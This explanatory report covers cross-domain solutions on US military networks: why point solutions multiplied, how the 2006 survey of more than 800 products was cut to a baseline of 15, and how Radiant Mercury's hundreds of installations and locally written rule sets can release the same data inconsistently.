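# The proliferation of point cross-domain solutions across US military networks

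## What a cross-domain solution is and what makes one a point solution

A cross-domain solution (CDS) is a controlled device or service that lets people or machines access or move information across computer networks with different classification levels. The US military relies heavily on them, and for decades its programs and commands each bought, approved and ran their own. A single product could have hundreds of installations. An installation that one organization buys and runs inside its own network is a point solution, also called "point-to-point" in official texts. The alternative is an enterprise service, which a designated provider runs for many organizations. Since at least 2015, the Department of Defense (DoD), which now also calls itself the Department of War, has told its components to prefer the enterprise service. AI laboratories face a related choice when they limit outbound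 traffic from their systems and then grant exceptions one at a time.

### Separate networks, and the traffic between them

The military classifies information by the damage its disclosure would do, and only people with the right clearance may see it. It enforces that rule with physically separate networks, so a person or malicious software on the unclassified network has no ordinary path to the Secret one. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a briefing by a Defense Department official (Adam, 2024), gives the main examples: NIPRNet, which carries unclassified but sensitive traffic; SIPRNet, which carries Secret traffic; and JWICS, the network for Top Secret intelligence. Each is a security domain, meaning it operates at one security level, under one policy and one authority. Secret networks for coalition partners are also separate domains, and so is the data bus inside a vehicle.

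Complete separation would make much military work impossible. Classified systems need time signals and satellite positioning, which come from outside. Commanders have to pass information to allies who hold no American clearance. *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, a primer from the Air Force Research Laboratory, cites a lack of information sharing as a key reason for the September 11, 2001, attacks.

Where no CDS exists, people carry the data by hand. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, describes how moving data from unclassified to classified systems often meant burning it onto CDs, until a military software service gained a CDS for the job. Adam lists fewer data spills, infections and thefts through removable media among the reasons to install a CDS. Many point solutions should therefore be compared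 with carrying data by hand, and by that comparison the command that bought one may well have made its network safer.

A CDS, like a firewall, blocks traffic at a network boundary. In Adam's comparison, a CDS joins networks at different security levels and allows selected traffic that would otherwise be blocked, while a firewall joins networks at the same level and blocks selected traffic that would otherwise pass. A CDS also examines the content of messages and files, whereas a firewall mostly examines the packets that carry them, and a CDS must pass special government testing before use.

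### Access, transfer and multilevel solutions

An access CDS lets one person work on several networks from one machine. A user at a Secret workstation opens a window onto the unclassified network. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down to that network and an image of the screen comes back, but no files move between the two. According to Adam, access solutions make up the largest number of fielded units, so a total that does not separate the types includes more of them than of any other type.

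A transfer CDS moves the data itself. The simplest kind is a diode, which allows traffic in one direction only. A guard checks each item against rules and then passes, alters or blocks it. Many guards work in both directions.

A multilevel CDS stores data of several classifications in one place, with a label on each item, and shows each user only what that user's domain and credentials permit. Adam treats it as a third type, usually combined with a transfer CDS that changes the labels, while AFRL treats it as a special case of transfer solution. Guards matter most for this report because each one holds a set of rules that somebody has to write and maintain.

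### One file through a guard

Suppose a supply officer on the Secret network has an unclassified spreadsheet of spare parts and wants to send it to a depot on the unclassified network. The details vary by product, but the spreadsheet follows roughly this path.

The officer's computer sends the file to the guard, and the connection ends there, since a guard does not forward network traffic as a router does. *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, from the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, describes the usual design, in which the communication protocol terminates on the sending side and resumes on the receiving side, with a one-way transfer between them. An attacker therefore cannot simply hold a connection open from one network to the other.

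The guard then checks the file's format. It matches the file to a channel, which is one configured data flow with a source, a destination and a direction, and compares the file with that channel's rule set. DoD's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), the instruction that governs these devices, requires the information's owner to specify the flow in advance, including the classification at each end, the data structure, the filtering and the transfer protocol. If the rule set allows a table with columns for part number, quantity and delivery date, a file with a fourth column fails.

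A file with the right structure goes on to the content filters, which AFRL describes in lay terms as preventing data spills and attacks on classified networks. For a file moving to a lower classification level, the main worry is a spill, such as a Secret marking in a cell or a hidden sheet that the officer forgot. For a file moving to a higher level, it is malicious code inside an innocent-looking document. The guard may remove the offending part or reject the whole file, depending on its rules.

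A person must then review some files. DoD requires this "reliable human review" where the limitations of a particular CDS make it necessary. The reviewer must know the subject and check that the material meets the security policy before it goes from the higher domain to the lower one. Fixed fields seldom need this review, but free text and photographs are harder to screen automatically. For example, a sentence can reveal a secret without containing any word a filter would catch.

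If the file passes, the guard opens a new connection on the unclassified side and delivers it. The guard also logs the transfer so that investigators can trace the file to the person who sent it.

The filters are only as good as their rules. A correctly formatted parts list might reveal which unit is about to deploy if the quantities are unusual enough, and the filters would still pass it. Two guards of the same make can also handle the same file differently because different offices configured them.

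### Point solution or enterprise service

Three organizations appear repeatedly in the history of these devices. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) manages the military's long-distance networks, keeps the inventory of CDSs, issues their authorizations and provides enterprise services. The National Security Agency (NSA) advises on security, sets standards for filters and supports the testing of products against attack. The third is a management office that oversees the whole field. It was chartered in March 2007 as the Unified Cross Domain Management Office, and a March 2014 memorandum established it as the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office. The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office formally replaced it on February 15, 2019, after two years of operation. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the current office is part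 of the NSA and is the focal point for cross-domain work across the whole US government. It maintains the baseline list of products that organizations may newly install and the sunset list of products that they must replace.

The official definitions come from DoD's *DISN Connection Process Guide*, which explains how to connect systems to the military's networks. The 2020 version defines a point-to-point CDS as one "purchased, implemented, and managed within the authorization boundary of the organization's own network". The authorization boundary is the set of equipment for which one official accepts the risk. An enterprise service uses one or more CDSs to offer automated capabilities to users and applications across security domains. Of the two classes of enterprise service, general-purpose services are open to all authorized users of the connected networks and handle many types of data,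 while mission-specific services are for one community, such as maritime forces, and handle a few types.

DoD adds a second condition, that point-to-point CDSs belong to an organization that cannot use an enterprise provider. This is better read as a reason for permitting a point solution than as part of the definition, because the same guide has a procedure for customers who decline a provider's offer and treats their guards as point-to-point. Under a literal reading, a command that could have used a provider but bought its own guard would have neither an enterprise nor a point-to-point CDS.

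When one command uses a guard that another command owns, DoD classifies the arrangement as "point to point" rather than as a shared service. The 2015 policy's table of options for organizations with a cross-domain need lists the use of another organization's operational CDS under that heading, even if the owner belongs to a different part of the department. The owner leads the security work. Under a support agreement, the second command provides a description of its data and of the risk in moving it.

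If the first command hands management of that guard to DISA, the machine, the rules and the two users stay the same, but the guard moves to the enterprise side of the table. DoD calls the result an "enterprise hosted CDS" and defines it as a point-to-point CDS that an enterprise provider manages and that further users may be able to share. Although the definition keeps the "point-to-point" label and the table drops it, the two cases show that the classification depends on who manages the guard, not on how many users or networks it serves. Despite what the name suggests, a single guard can connect three or more domains, as AFRL notes.

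Distinguishing point solutions from enterprise ones by who manages them makes sense given officials' goals. Adam reports that authorizing officials are pushing strongly to move point-to-point installations to enterprise providers to reduce long-term security and sustainment costs. Sharing a neighboring organization's guard avoids the purchase of a second one, but a local office still has to patch the shared guard and answer for its rules.

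DoD counts tactical CDSs, which operate in places such as combat vehicles and aircraft, as point-to-point. Adam treats tactical as a separate setting and uses "point-to-point" only for local installations outside it. Depending on the definition used, a total for point solutions could therefore include every guard on a warship or none of them.

### Four ways to count

A 2006 survey found more than 800 cross-domain products, while the figures for individual guards often refer to installations. Such numbers do not measure the same thing, and four units are easily mixed up:

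- **Product types**: the different makes and models in use.
- **Installed units**: the physical or virtual devices in place.
- **Approvals**: the official permissions to operate them.
- **Channels**: the configured data flows that pass through them.

DoD's approval rules explain much of the difference. Each approved CDS gets a ticket number in three parts, such as 1234-0001-001. The first part identifies an organization's configuration, the second a particular device and the third the version of the ticket. Guards need separate tickets if they are at different locations or differ at all in configuration. Identical guards can share a ticket if the organization installs and tests them together in the same place.

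A hypothetical headquarters has one Secret network. In its main building, two identical product A guards share the work, and both can carry the same five channels. A third product A guard, in an annex across town, has three channels. A one-way device, product B, brings in a time signal.

| Installation | Product | Units | Open tickets | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard pair, main building | A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
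| Guard, annex | A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Time feed, main building | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2 types** | **4** | **3** | **9** |

So this headquarters has two, three, four or nine cross-domain solutions, and an official could defend any of the figures. (The nine counts each of the pair's shared channels once. Counting them on each machine would give fourteen.)

The totals also change independently. If the annex needs a fourth channel, DoD's rules for point-to-point guards normally require a new ticket, ending in 002, and the old one closes when the new one becomes operational. The headquarters then has ten channels and still has three open tickets, although four have been issued in total. Most authorization letters last no more than a year, so a guard that runs unchanged for three years can have one ticket and three letters.

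The number of approvals can also be far lower than the number of devices. DoD allows one authorization to cover identical units in mobile platforms or training systems, up to a stated maximum, if the owner tracks each unit and has a plan to control their proliferation. Fifty vehicles with the same guard could then appear as one approval.

What to count depends on the problem being measured. The work of repeated accreditation grows with the number of approvals, while patching work grows with the number of devices and the variety of products. The problem of inconsistent rules depends on the number of channels. An attacker's opportunities depend on both the devices and the flows through them, so no single total measures that risk.

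The choice of unit also affects what a move to enterprise services appears to achieve. A provider can add a customer's flow to a guard it already runs. DoD has a shortened procedure for doing this under the existing ticket if the new flow uses the same pair of networks, data types and filter as one already approved. If the invented headquarters moved all its traffic to a provider this way, it could retire its four devices and close its three tickets, but the nine flows would still cross the boundary.

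## The 2006 survey that found more than 800 cross-domain products

The figure most often quoted for the spread of CDSs across US networks is "more than 800". It comes from a list that officials began in 2006, when the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies first tried to work out together which CDSs they were running. The list held items that somebody believed to be CDS products, but some were not CDSs.

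### A joint office with money behind it

John Grimes and Dale Meyerrose set up the Unified Cross Domain Management Office in July 2006. Grimes was the Pentagon's chief information officer (CIO), and Meyerrose held the same post under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Published founding dates vary. The *Information Sharing Environment Implementation Plan*, a November 2006 government plan for sharing terrorism information, gives March 2006, while Route Fifty's *New office to oversee data transfer across classification levels* (2007) reports that the office started work on March 1, 2007. Route Fifty's *DOD, spy agencies expand sharing plans* (2007) reports that the two men signed its charter that day. The office already existed by August 2006, when Meyerrose and Grimes (2006) told a conference about it.

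Marianne Bailey, who was directing the office by 2008, attributed the proliferation to organizations that had for years developed cross-domain mechanisms privately, for their own applications, and then had to support them alone. A customer who needed to move data had nowhere to go for help and often built another mechanism. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies also had separate standards, policies and accrediting officials. Large numbers of new components entered the department's certification process, where approval took one to two years, and even customers who waited that long did not get the sharing they needed.

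Other accounts support the point about separate standards. Route Fifty's *CDMO will make you a believer*, which covered a March 2007 trade show talk by Edward Bryant, the office's chief technical director, describes three sets of accreditation rules, one each for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the civilian agencies. Some Pentagon agencies had also attached their own notes. A Boeing program manager, whose company sold a guard, said in Defense One's *Cross-domain office aims for secure data sharing* that agencies and departments had each kept their own list of approved CDSs. Meyerrose reversed the cause and effect, complaining in Route Fifty (2006) that there were so many of these devices "that we don't have standards". Both can be true, since a lack of common rules encourages separate designs, which in turn make common rules harder to write.

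Grimes also told the August conference that some of the initiatives had left holes through which adversaries could reach the network, but he gave no example.

Bryant said that an earlier Pentagon working group on CDSs got agencies to cooperate to some extent but failed because it lacked high-level authority. The new office did not make policy either, but it acted for two CIOs. One of them, the intelligence CIO, could have funding held for purchases that broke common standards, according to Meyerrose's deputy for IT governance in Route Fifty's *DNI focuses on IT architecture for intel community* (2006). Bryant said that more program managers were bringing their systems in for approval and admitting that they had not realized the office was serious. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 6211.02C* (2008), an instruction on network connections, later gave the office a formal role in approvals by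 moving the duties of an older assessment panel to a board that the office's director chaired.

### From more than 800 items to 15

The office started with five people and an assignment to cut the list of mechanisms in operation to 24. Grimes and Meyerrose thought 24 would meet the needs of both communities without much redundancy. They chose that number before the two communities had agreed on what a cross-domain mechanism was, so they based it on what they judged manageable rather than on the survey.

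Five people could not do the work alone, so the office's leaders asked the CIOs of the major agencies for full-time staff and for experts to join a shared team. The team soon found that its members used different words for the same things, so it wrote definitions before it sorted anything. Its definition of a cross-domain mechanism included procedures for transferring data by hand as well as automatic transfers. The office released these definitions in January 2007.

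The team began with a list of more than 800 items believed to be cross-domain products. It drew up fairly simple criteria, worked through the list over three months and accepted 15 items, less than 2 percent.

Bryant's talk gives the best idea of how the selection worked. His staff asked each program manager what compelling advantage a system had over the products already chosen, and a system that added no useful function stayed off the list. When one system turned out to have Army roots, Bryant brought in a colleague with an Army background to help with the decision. A test of this kind favors whatever the team happens to accept early, since each later candidate has to beat it. For products that came along afterwards, the office set three conditions:

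- **Capability**: the product had to fill a gap, extend existing capabilities significantly or lower the cost.
- **Certification**: it had to complete testing with no findings of concern.
- **Support**: it had to have at least three years of maintenance ahead of it.

Fifteen products survived to the baseline list of July 2007. The list has 17 entries, with nine for transfer, six for access and two for multilevel products, because two products appear under both transfer and access. Among the 15 were Radiant Mercury and the Air Force's ISSE, two widely installed guards. Each product was approved for particular crossings, such as Top Secret to Secret, so a listed product was not necessarily suitable for a given pair of networks.

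### What happened to the rest

The team put the remaining items into other categories, including research projects, products in development, legacy devices and supporting tools, and left them for a later effort. GCN's *Web extra*, a 2008 interview with Bailey in a government computing magazine, explains that some cross-domain solutions were methods of carrying data by hand on disks and other media, rather than software or hardware. The 785 or more items left off the list were therefore not all surplus guards. Without a published breakdown, it is impossible to tell how many were duplicates, prototypes or manual transfer methods.

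In September 2006 Meyerrose wanted to set an end date for all but about 20 of the devices, with some dates only weeks away. Route Fifty's *Certification and accreditation reforms gain traction* (2007) reported that by the following March the plan was to phase out funding for more than 700 systems and spend the money on supporting those that remained. Meyerrose also said that some of the systems had no program manager, many of these having been bought from a company, which must have made it hard to know whom to tell to stop using them.

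The baseline applied only to new installations, so shortening the list did not remove guards that were already in use. The restriction on new installations took effect gradually. In August 2008, GCN was still writing that the listed products would "eventually" become the only ones developers could routinely use without special permission.

Retirement took longer still. *Approved tools to share secured information remain underutilized*, an article by Ed Hammersla, an executive at the vendor Trusted Computer Solutions, reproduces the list of December 1, 2009. Five of its 15 products had sunset dates, including the listed versions of Radiant Mercury and ISSE. Organizations could not deploy them after October 1, 2010, but had two more years, until October 31, 2012, to remove them from the inventory. The dates applied to particular versions, so a command could presumably meet them by upgrading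 the guard it had. In 2015, Department of Defense policy still provided for legacy CDSs that were not on the baseline list. It required their replacement within a period that the official responsible for the system had to agree to, but set no common deadline.

The list also did not limit the number of copies. The office offered baseline products for reuse as point solutions as well as for enterprise services, so a command could buy another copy of an approved guard and run it alone. The Defense One commentary *Cross domain office produces visible results* (2012) pointed out that an agency deploying a listed product in a similar way could reuse earlier test evidence and field it sooner. Fewer makes are also easier to test and patch. But a guard that is quicker to approve is also easier to justify buying, so the list may have led to some installations that a longer process would have discouraged.

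### Why the published figures disagree

Accounts of how many products remained after the reduction range from a dozen to two dozen. Most of the differences come from counts taken on different dates or covering different categories.

| Date | Figure | Given by | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 24 | Grimes and Meyerrose | The target |
| September 2006 | About 20 | Meyerrose, in Route Fifty | The target, in round numbers |
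| March 2007 | About 14 | Bryant, in Route Fifty | Baseline products while the list was in preparation |
| March 2007 | 14, plus 11 niche applications | Route Fifty | Baseline products and special cases |
| July 2007 | 15 | The office's own list | Baseline products |
| August 2008 | About two dozen, plus a handful of exceptions | GCN | Probably baseline products and niche applications together |
| December 2009 | 15 | The office's list, in Hammersla | Baseline products |
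| July 2011 | About a dozen, plus a handful of supporting technologies | Defense One | Probably the main products alone |
| February 2012 | 15 to 20 | Defense One | The usual length of the list |

The 14 products and 11 niche applications of March 2007 add up to 25, which is very likely where "two dozen" came from. The July 2007 and December 2009 lists each have 15 products, but three were dropped between those dates and three others were added.

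Accounts also differ on how long the effort took. The team spent three months sorting the list. GCN wrote in 2008 that the reduction had happened over the past five years, although the office was then only two years old. The longer period may include the failed working group, or it may be a mistake. Neither figure measures how long it took to retire equipment.

No official public total of deployed CDSs seems to exist for these years. The closest figure is Meyerrose's remark in September 2006 that there were "over a thousand of these kind of things in all of our networks". He was talking about boxes that filter information, but he added that some could be manual procedures, so it is unclear exactly what he was counting. In GCN's *Secure sharing of sensitive data* (2008), Hammersla, whose company sold software for reaching several networks from one desktop, estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 were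 installed, though he thought that was probably high. He may have been counting workstations.

The office itself probably did not know the total. In August 2008 Bailey said that it had begun "deep dives" to capture every operational cross-domain system in the intelligence agencies, which suggests that the list of 800 was not a complete inventory.

### Why a manager would buy a separate guard

A separate guard was often a sensible purchase for an individual program manager, so the list of more than 800 products is not necessarily a record of waste.

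In 2006, a program with its own guard controlled the schedule and the rules. A hypothetical manager might have had eighteen months to get a new Army system sending radar tracks from the Secret network to a coalition network. Meyerrose complained that some guards could handle radar tracks or attachments and others could not, and the manager would have had no central office to ask which one would work. If a neighboring command owned a suitable guard, its approval might have rested on different rules, and reconfiguring it would have meant more work and risk for that command with no benefit. A shared service was hardly an option either, since even in 2008 the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency had only begun to deploy listed products for several customers.

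Many programs also discovered late that they needed a CDS. In *Solving the Cross-Domain Conundrum*, a research paper written at the Army War College, Army colonel Koelsch (2013) blames the rules for certifying that military systems can work together. Those rules did not require a program to declare the data that would pass between copies of its own system on different networks. A command system with one copy on the unclassified network and another on the Secret network could pass its review without any way to synchronize the two copies. Managers tended to put off the problem until after the system was first fielded, or to rely on an outside service to solve it. By then the system's data formats were fixed, and the program had to find a CDS to suit them. Koelsch observes that the less thought goes into the systems on either side, the more the CDS has to do, which pushes a program toward a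 guard configured for it alone.

Koelsch puts the price of an enterprise-level CDS at hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy and field, and expects CDSs distributed among individual systems to cost even more. Organizations also usually kept contractors on hand to maintain the devices and adjust their rules. A program manager could weigh these costs against the mission, but could more easily leave out the risk to everyone else on the two networks, because it did not come out of the program's budget. Bailey said that many existing connections were justified by mission need alone, without enough thought for protecting the networks and their data. A purchase could therefore be reasonable for the program and still leave the military as a whole worse off.

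### Managers who could not describe their data

Bryant's experience weakens this defense. He told the trade show audience that he had yet to meet a program manager with a system linking two domains who could explain in detail what information had to cross and why. Without that understanding, a manager cannot judge whether existing guards could carry the data.

This was one official's impression. Bryant did not say how many managers he meant, and he met them while deciding whether their systems belonged on the list, which may have made him harder to satisfy. But Koelsch, writing six years later from the users' perspective, reached much the same view and called poor description of requirements the biggest deficiency in the field. Koelsch drew on a step-by-step analysis of a generic command system and examples from the services, but no survey. The two accounts are independent enough to take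 seriously, though neither shows how common the problem was.

Vague requirements also lead to bigger purchases. Bryant said that "we tend to overbuild" because nobody knows whether a feature will solve the problem. For a manager in doubt, a guard with too many functions is safer than one that lacks a function the mission needs. Managers may have been acting rationally, but the finding means that much of the case for separate guards rested on needs that nobody had written down. Until someone wrote them down, the office could not tell special requirements from ordinary ones.

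Bryant reported that the office had defined 20 sets of data that flow across CDSs, which suggests that the needs varied less than the equipment. Twenty guards might not be enough, because two programs can move the same kind of file under different release rules. Still, with only 20 data sets, it is hard to believe that several hundred products were truly distinct.

### Duplicated research and a shared need for weather data

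Products still in development also duplicated one another. The office gathered the requirements of both communities into a list of 31 capabilities, such as e-mail exchange, video conferencing and detection of hidden content. It then compared the research and development programs it could find with that list. Most of the programs were aimed at the same five or six requirements. Nobody coordinated the programs or tracked them centrally, so a customer had great difficulty finding out whether another organization was already working on the same problem.

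Meanwhile, some needs went unmet. According to Bryant, none of the approved products could handle streaming data in March 2007. A few months earlier, the Information Sharing Environment plan had described existing CDSs as relying largely on text searches, handling graphics and multimedia poorly, and almost always needing a human reviewer for transfers to a lower level. Some overlap in research is healthy because teams may try different methods and one may fail. But overlap is harder to justify when the teams do not know about each other and there are obvious gaps elsewhere.

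In November 2007 the office began holding review sessions. In each, a vendor and its government sponsor had an hour to explain a program's requirements, schedule, funding and risks to a panel of experts. By the time of Bailey's GCN interview, the panel was meeting about three days a month. The office issued its first summary of cross-domain investment in March 2008 and planned to recommend that the CIOs end some programs, merge others and start new ones where there were gaps. It is unclear how many programs ended.

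The office worked with the Air Force, the Navy and the Defense Information Systems Agency to study whether enterprise services could meet their shared cross-domain requirements for weather information. Under the older pattern, each military service would have bought its own guard. Bailey told GCN in 2008 that the first phase was complete and had provided useful guidance, but gave no estimate of the savings or of how many separate connections a common service might replace. Weather is a favorable case because forecasts tend to come in regular formats and many users want the same ones. A service that handled them well might still struggle with intelligence reports written in free text.

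## Radiant Mercury: one guard, hundreds of installations and their rule sets

Radiant Mercury was a single entry among the 15 products on the baseline list of July 2007. Two years later, its manufacturer had a contract to support 483 copies around the world, according to a company announcement (Lockheed Martin, 2009). Every copy needs rules about what may leave the network, and shortening the list of products did not reduce the number of rule sets.

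Lockheed Martin developed the guard for the Navy in 1992. Nextgov's *Lockheed Wins $45 Million Award for Continued Cross Domain Software Support* (2014) reports that the Navy installed it on command ships and aircraft carriers, and that Pacific Command, Central Command and the intelligence agencies came to use it too. Much of its work is with tracks, reports of a ship's or aircraft's position and heading. A track may be Top Secret because of the sensor that produced it, but the crew who need it are cleared only for Secret. Before automated guards, an analyst had to edit each report by hand, and the target could have moved by the time the report arrived.

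### What happens to a formatted message

The fullest public description of the mechanism is *Automatic information sanitizer*, a Lockheed Martin patent application published in 2002 and available on Google Patents. *A Survey of Cross Domain Solutions for Distributed Mission Training* (Ross, Oliver and Ryan, 2020) links it to the message software inside Radiant Mercury. Versions now in the field may differ in detail.

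The guard first finds the specification for the incoming message's format, then uses it to split the message into fields and check each one, for example for length and permitted characters. The specifications are stored in files outside the main program, so engineers can add a format without rewriting the software. Writing the specifications can still be a large undertaking. Ross and colleagues cite a project that needed more than 26,000 of them to pass data one way through the guard from one family of military simulations.

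The guard then applies rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. A rule might delete the sensor field whenever it contains a certain value. Rules can also add, replace, round or adjust a value, strip out free text, or send the message to a human operator. The guard first applies the rules that cover everything from a given source. It then makes a copy for each group of recipients and applies that group's own rules, so one report can leave the guard in several versions. In the patent's example, all the Tomahawk missile ships on a channel can form one group because they have the same clearance.

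A separate module compares each altered copy with a list of release constraints. If the copy meets them, the guard lowers its classification and sends it in the format the recipient's system expects. This check can catch a mistake in the rules that altered the message. But the rules and the constraints come from the same security guidance, so if the guidance wrongly allows something, both will let it through.

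A human still has to review imagery files and other nonstandard messages, according to the U.S. Navy's *Tactical Command System* (2012), a budget document.

### How a rule set is written, tested and approved

According to the patent text on Google Patents, the rules come from security guidance for the site where the guard operates. Staff may write them locally or import them from another system. An operator sets the order in which they run, generally under two-person control, so that one person makes a change and a second approves it.

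*Cross Domain Rule Set Verification Tools and Process Improvements* (McElveen, Liedy and colleagues, 2010) describes the work behind such rules in more detail. It covers a different guard, which connects Air Force flight simulators at different security levels, but the task is much the same. The work begins with a meeting of the data owners, the simulator developers and the programmers who will write the rules. They collect the classification guides, which list the secret facts about an aircraft.

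The team then has to identify which messages would reveal those facts. In the paper's invented example, an aircraft's fuel consumption and total flying time are sensitive. Anyone who sees when the aircraft takes off and lands can work out how long it flew, and a filter that searched for the word "fuel" would do little to prevent that. So the team writes a plan in ordinary English, with one rule to block every message that reveals a takeoff or landing and another to block the messages an instructor generates to resupply the aircraft. The plan also includes instructions for people, such as telling pilots not to make certain radio calls.

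Once everyone involved agrees on the plan, the team turns each technical rule into a short piece of logic and then into code. The simulator vendors must also certify how their machines represent the features the rules protect, since a rule that alters the wrong field leaves the sensitive data exposed. Testers run traffic through the guard and compare what arrives on the lower-classification side with what the rules should allow. A session can involve millions of packets, and the team may return to the plan several times before the approving official accepts the rule set.

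Rules that are too permissive reveal secrets, and rules that are too strict make the training less useful. McElveen and colleagues also warn that recipients may infer protected facts from individually harmless messages. Their guard reduces this risk by passing only about ten types of message, some of them altered, but they acknowledge some risk remains. The resulting rules cover one high-side program. Another program with different secrets needs its own classification guides, meetings and tests.

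### 483 systems, 420 sites, 800 instances

Published totals for Radiant Mercury are given in at least two units, systems and sites. C4ISRNET's *Lockheed Martin wins Navy intel contract* (2015) quotes the company as saying that US and allied users had the guard at more than 400 sites, the same figure that Lockheed Martin (2010) had given. The 2009 figure of 483 counts systems, so the difference between it and the 2015 figure is not evidence that use of the guard declined.

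| Date | Figure | Unit | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 483 | Systems under field support | Lockheed Martin |
| December 2010 | More than 400 | Sites | Lockheed Martin |
| February 2012 | Over 420 | Sites | U.S. Navy |
| February 2012 | 660 | "Fielded", presumably systems | U.S. Navy |
| February 2015 | More than 400 | Sites | C4ISRNET |
| 2018 | Over 800 | Instances | Ross and colleagues |

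The Navy's two figures for 2012 imply about three systems for every two sites. If "instances" are also systems, the total grew by about two-thirds between 2009 and 2018. The baseline list was in force throughout, and by 2015 official policy was to prefer enterprise services. The figures do not separate point solutions from guards that an enterprise provider ran, so some of the growth may have been in the enterprise services that officials wanted.

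None of the figures is a count of rule sets. Lockheed Martin advertised that the guard could support data flows to hundreds of channels at once, but many installations probably use only a few. The number of distinct rule sets in use could be well above the number of machines if each group of recipients has its own rules, or below it if many sites imported the same ones.

The customers vary widely. The U.S. Navy's *Tactical Command System* (2017) lists the Air Force's program for sharing missile warnings, the Army's system for tracking friendly forces, the Missile Defense Agency, the Navy's cyber defense command, maritime operations centers, a satellite communications system and test ranges. A later contract also covers the P-8A patrol aircraft.

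### Moving the cost to the programs

Radiant Mercury has long charged its users, who pay a surcharge on every new order and an annual fee for every system in operation. The Navy used to contribute a smaller sum from its central budget for development and infrastructure. It had planned to provide $1.2 million for fiscal 2018 but cut that to nothing. According to the 2017 budget document, a cross-domain solution was still needed, but the programs using Radiant Mercury would now pay its costs and the cost of complying with the CDS process. A year later, the U.S. Navy's *Tactical Command System* (2018) described the guard as "a 100% fee-for-service program" and showed no central development money through fiscal 2023.

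Lockheed Martin (2015) announced two contracts with a combined ceiling of $90 million over five years. The Navy awarded another in August 2019. *Lockheed to Help Update Navy Data Transfer System Under Potential $92M Contract* (Nelson, 2019) put its potential value at $92.2 million over ten years. The Navy did not seek competing bids, on the grounds that only one company could do the work.

Orders then came in faster than the original schedule implied. The first period was worth $44.3 million and could have lasted until August 2024, but HigherGov's *N0003919D0006*, a record of the contract, dates the option period from October 2021. In February 2025 the Navy raised the ceiling to $104.2 million but kept the end date of September 2029. By October 2025 the orders were worth about $103.7 million, which left only about half a million dollars under the ceiling, so any substantial new work would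 need a further increase or a new contract. HigherGov also lists Lockheed Martin as the incumbent in a forecast for a contract called "Cross-Domain Solutions".

These funding arrangements probably affect the guards' rules too. A program that pays for its own guard has a reason to get its own data flows working, but much less reason to pay someone to compare its rules with another program's, and the budget documents show no separate fund for doing so. The annual fee gives customers a reason to share guards, but the office running Radiant Mercury loses income when they do.

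### How one approved product enforces many policies

Product tests and rule-set tests check different things. When the Navy develops a new version of Radiant Mercury, the developer tests it in front of government witnesses, an independent team tests it again, and laboratories at the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency then run the certification tests. Passing these tests is good evidence that the guard will follow its rules, such as a rule to round latitudes, but it does not show whether a particular command should round them, which depends on that command's security guidance.

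Radiant Mercury's documented uses vary. In a 2003 naval exercise, it linked a US-only Secret network with a Secret network that Australia, Britain and Canada could also use, so the rules depended on nationality rather than classification level. At a test range in Nevada, it connects a Secret air-defense system with unclassified equipment and filters traffic in both directions. In the Army technical report *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, Arnold (2016) found that one Army command appeared to have certified the guard only for moving data up to classified networks, although the product works in both directions.

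### An invented example: two versions of one ship's position

Suppose that Command A and Command B receive the same report on a foreign ship and both pass it to an allied headquarters, each through its own Radiant Mercury. Command A does not want the ally to know how accurately American sensors can locate a ship, so its guard rounds the coordinates to the nearest half degree. Nobody at Command B has thought about sensor accuracy, and its guard deletes the sensor's name but leaves the coordinates unchanged.

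| Version | Latitude | Longitude | Where the ship could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 34.5° N | 26.0° E | A box of about 30 by 25 nautical miles |
| Command B | 34.38° N | 25.83° E | A box about half a nautical mile across |

The two messages have the same time and track number, so the ally can match them and learn the exact position. The ally also learns how precise the sensor is, which Command A meant to hide. Each guard has applied its rules correctly. Command A's staff could not find the leak by testing their own rule set, because the leak is in Command B's traffic.

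The ally can combine the two commands' reports to locate the ship more precisely than either intended, even if both hide the exact position under rules that look strict enough alone. If Command B also starts rounding to half a degree, but always rounds down, it reports 34.0° N, 25.5° E, which means a latitude between 34.0° and 34.5°. Command A's figure means a latitude between 34.25° and 34.75°. Only the range from 34.25° to 34.5° fits both, and the longitude narrows in the same way, so the ship must be in a quarter of the area that either command meant to disclose.

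Suppose a higher headquarters decides that allies should receive ship positions only to the nearest whole degree. If twelve guards release the report, and each has three groups of allied recipients with their own rules, the change affects thirty-six rules as well as the release constraints that check the results. Somebody at each site has to find, rewrite and test the relevant rules, get them approved and load them. Even if each site independently has a 95 percent chance of finishing on time, there is only a 54 percent chance that all twelve will.

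Staff at a site that misses the deadline may not notice. Their guard keeps sending half-degree positions, the messages still arrive, and the allies have no reason to complain about the extra detail. If the headquarters had loosened the policy instead, recipients at the late sites would soon have asked why their data was worse than everyone else's. Mistakes that release too much are therefore likely to last longer than mistakes that block too much, unless someone checks the rule sets.

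Much of this work is avoidable. A site can import a rule set that another site has already tested. The Navy's plans for fiscal 2013 included better remote configuration of Radiant Mercury through a web interface. On the Air Force's training network, a central management station deploys the rules to the remote guards. But a central office can push out a common rule only if it knows which guards release the data and has the authority to change them.

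### Documented differences and inferred leaks

The public record shows that Radiant Mercury sites have their own rules and use the guard for different purposes. It does not seem to include a case in which two sites sent the same recipient conflicting versions of a report, or an audit comparing their rule sets. The patent's reference to "human subjectivity and inconsistency" is about people applying release rules by hand, and is part of the manufacturer's argument for buying an automatic guard. An automatic guard treats the same message the same way every time, but guards at two sites with different rules can still treat it differently.

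The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Real rule sets reveal what they protect, so McElveen and colleagues had to invent the entries in their examples. An official who found a mismatch would also have good reason to classify the finding. With hundreds of installations and locally derived rules, some sites have very likely handled the same data differently. It is unknown how often this happened or whether it ever exposed a military secret.

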